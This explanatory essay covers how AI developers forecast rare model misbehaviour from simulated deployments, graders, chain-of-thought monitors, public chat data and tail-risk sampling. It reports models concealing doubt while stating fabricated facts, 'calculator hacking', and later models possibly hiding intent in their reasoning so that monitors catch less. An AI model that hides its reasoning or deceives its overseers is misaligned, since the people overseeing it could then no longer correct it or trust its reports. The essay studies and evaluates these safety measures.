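All of these comparisons are between rates of flagged replies. The same grader produced the forecast and measured the outcome, so agreement shows that OpenAI predicted how often the grader would flag replies, not that the flags were right.

Suppose that a grader catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 18 of every 100,000 harmless replies, a far lower false-alarm rate than any grader in the earlier sections achieved. The new model misbehaves twice as often as the old one:

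| Per 100,000 replies | Real cases | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Flagged in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 | 1.6 | 18 | 19.6 |
| New model | 4 | 3.2 | 18 | 21.2 |

A forecast of 21 would be almost exact, even though 85% of the flags would be wrong and a doubling of real misbehaviour would look like an 8% rise. Assuming no change would also look accurate, because the false alarms are steady. Correcting the rates for the grader's errors, as in the Rogan–Gladen method, would require knowing the false-alarm rate to within a few replies per 100,000.

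Williams and colleagues say they reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. They accept that the graders may be imperfect, and they report no sensitivity or false-alarm rate for the 20 categories. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that the labels may have limited precision for rare behaviours, and that the grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise.

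OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a possible reason. Removing identifying details from conversations may cause false alarms for fabricated facts, possibly more often for one model than another. The card also describes a false alarm on the difficult prompts, where GPT-5.5's failure rate for hate was 13%, compared with 6% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the grader had flagged translations of hateful text, although its rules allow such translations.

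People could check the precision of the flags fairly quickly. At a rate of 35 per 100,000, the grader would have flagged about 250 replies for calculator hacking in the GPT-5.4 sample, few enough for one person to read. Finding the cases the grader missed would take much more work.

OpenAI has published some evidence on the sensitivity of a different grader, the monitor that checks its coding agents. On 21 real transcripts that people had labelled as seriously misaligned, the monitor caught 97.6%, averaged over ten runs per transcript. On 63 borderline transcripts, it caught 69%. Even a perfect score on 21 transcripts would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 13%. If the monitor had helped to find those 21 transcripts, the 97.6% would overstate its sensitivity.

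### Graders that read the model's reasoning

For misaligned actions, the graders read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Some categories are defined by that reasoning. For example, a reply counts as containing a fabricated fact only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. If a new model wrote fewer such indications, the flagged rate would fall in both the simulation and real use, and the forecast would look accurate even if the model misled users just as often.

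Williams and colleagues think models' reasoning is generally still readable enough, but that later models may skip steps or learn to hide their intent. In September, OpenAI said that it is harder to infer what GPT-6 Astra is doing from its reasoning than it was with GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation of internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, but the flags would also have halved if less readable reasoning had made the monitor half as sensitive.

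### New kinds of misbehaviour and the detection floor

A grader can count only the behaviours it has instructions for, so the automatic search for new ones matters. Williams and colleagues knew of only one significant new misalignment in ChatGPT over these releases, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. When they ran the search on a simulation of that release, it found the behaviour. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

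OpenAI searched about 700,000 real conversations after releasing GPT-5.4 and found no new behaviours. It had assumed in advance that the search would always recognise a new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten such behaviours. A behaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 conversations would occur 20 times in the sample on average, and would have a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. Over ten behaviours, the chance of missing any that were at least this common is therefore at most 5%.

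The detection floor in this test was therefore about 3 per 100,000, provided the search never misses a behaviour that occurs ten times. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that floor would occur more than 28,000 times a day. OpenAI's summary gives a lower floor for the simulations, 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000 messages.

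The search may also recognise new behaviours less reliably than known ones. OpenAI tested this on its coding monitor by removing a category's description from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of serious cases in that category at least the second-highest rating used in practice, but it gave fewer than half of them the highest rating. At the time, people mainly reviewed transcripts with the highest ratings, so they might never have read most of the other serious cases.

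### What outsiders can do with public conversations

OpenAI can't share its users' conversations, but outsiders can run a similar simulation with WildChat, the collection that Anthropic used to set its refusal thresholds. WildChat contains conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to make public in return for free access. Williams and colleagues had each of three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecast misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI traffic. Simulations on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

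In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of 11 of the rate in deployment. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to check whether a failure rate is below a release limit. The simulation also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in deployment, although the WildChat conversations predate the behaviour by more than a year.

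Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned actions rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty nearly tripled. They report errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely connected with agents, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6 for all misaligned actions unless they calculated the two figures differently. Poor results for agents are not surprising, because WildChat conversations are mostly short and rarely involve tools.

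Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, the WildChat ranking was almost the same as Petri's. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. Switching the grader to o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share that preference. Because WildChat conversations are public, outsiders can have people check the flags, which they can't do with OpenAI's own traffic.

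### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A simulation can't forecast a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations unless it covers many millions of conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates such risks from queries that have not yet produced a failure. Its method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same query in different ways. Even if every answer to a query so far has been harmless, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer is a warning sign.

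They measure the probability for each test query, then study how the highest one grows as the number of queries increases. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only 1 query in *n* exceeds. In their tests, the highest values roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-b}$$

They estimate *c* and *b* from the ten riskiest test queries and extend the curve to the number of queries expected in use. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The left-hand side is then 13.8. Here is what the curve would predict if that number fell by 15%, 20% or 25% with each tenfold increase in queries:

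| Number of queries | 15% fall | 20% fall | 25% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 2.7% | 8.6% |

A small error in the slope has little effect on short-range forecasts, but the effect grows as the forecast extends further. The slope is estimated from only ten points, and Jones and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to which queries are in the test.

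The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the work, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Over a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72% and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the test queries, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the power law.

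Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without generating any answers, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, they generated hundreds of answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would produce that keyword in more than half of its answers.

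The method assumes that the test queries and the queries in use come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when attackers adapt to the model or when people find new uses for it. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion covers a million times as many.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

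Measuring small probabilities by asking the same query again and again is expensive. If the chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers will contain none about 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the cost by importance sampling, which means drawing answers from an altered model that gives harmful ones more often and then correcting for the alteration. With *k* answers *x*ᵢ to the same query, the estimate is

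$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here *h* is 1 if a grader calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, and the fraction is the original model's probability of giving that answer divided by the altered model's. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to give each of them. About 50 of 500 answers from the altered model will be harmful. Each counts as one thousandth, so they add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

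The researchers made the unsafe version by changing the model's internal activations as it generated text. They had to keep this version fairly similar to the original, or a few answers with very large weights could dominate the estimate. On five small open models and 313 harmful requests, 1,000 answers per request generally gave results close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. For sycophancy and invented facts, the method needed about a twentieth as many samples.

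Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests. Rewording had an even larger effect, and a slight change to one request about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%.

A developer therefore needs estimates for many wordings. The researchers used estimates for 30% of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the highest risk among the other 70%. But each original request had 25 versions, so a random split would have put versions of nearly every request in both groups. Predicting the risk of requests on new subjects would be a harder test.

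The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outsiders can't use it on commercial models. Very low estimates are also hard to verify, because an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 occurs only once on average in 10,000 samples. If the original model can give some kind of harmful answer that the unsafe model seldom gives, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. Because *h* comes from a grader, the method estimates how often the grader would call an answer harmful.

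Both methods give the risk for a particular set of queries. To turn that into a rate in use, a developer also needs to know how often people send such queries, which deployment simulation provides. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. They haven't yet tested this on rare failures.

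### Using a forecast in a release decision

A forecast is most useful for finding changes that the developer should investigate. In June, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would be about 40% more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It concluded that the new model still met its safety bar but did not give a numerical limit. OpenAI ran simulations of both models so that errors affecting both equally would largely cancel out. It treated a change as significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories, so a developer should repeat the simulation on fresh conversations before acting on a single result.

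A forecast needs a margin for error before it is compared with a fixed limit. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were less than half the actual flagged rate in five of the 20 categories and more than double it in none. Multiplying every forecast by four would have made it at least as high as the actual rate in 19 categories. The exception was calculator hacking, whose adjusted forecast of 7 per 100,000 would have met a limit of 10 even though the actual rate was 35. Developers should therefore use a much larger margin for behaviours that involve tools, at least until the simulation has reproduced the old model's known rates for them. OpenAI now reports this check, and the median gap for GPT-5.5 was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned actions.

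Comparing the forecast with what happens after release also makes it harder for a developer to ignore its mistakes, but only if the measurements stay the same. OpenAI said in June that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. In April it had forecast a harassment rate of 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5, and in June it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no significant difference in harassment between the two models that June, so most of the gap almost certainly came from changes in the simulation, the grader or the sample of conversations. When OpenAI improves the simulation, it could keep the old version and its graders running for one more release so that it can still check its published forecasts.
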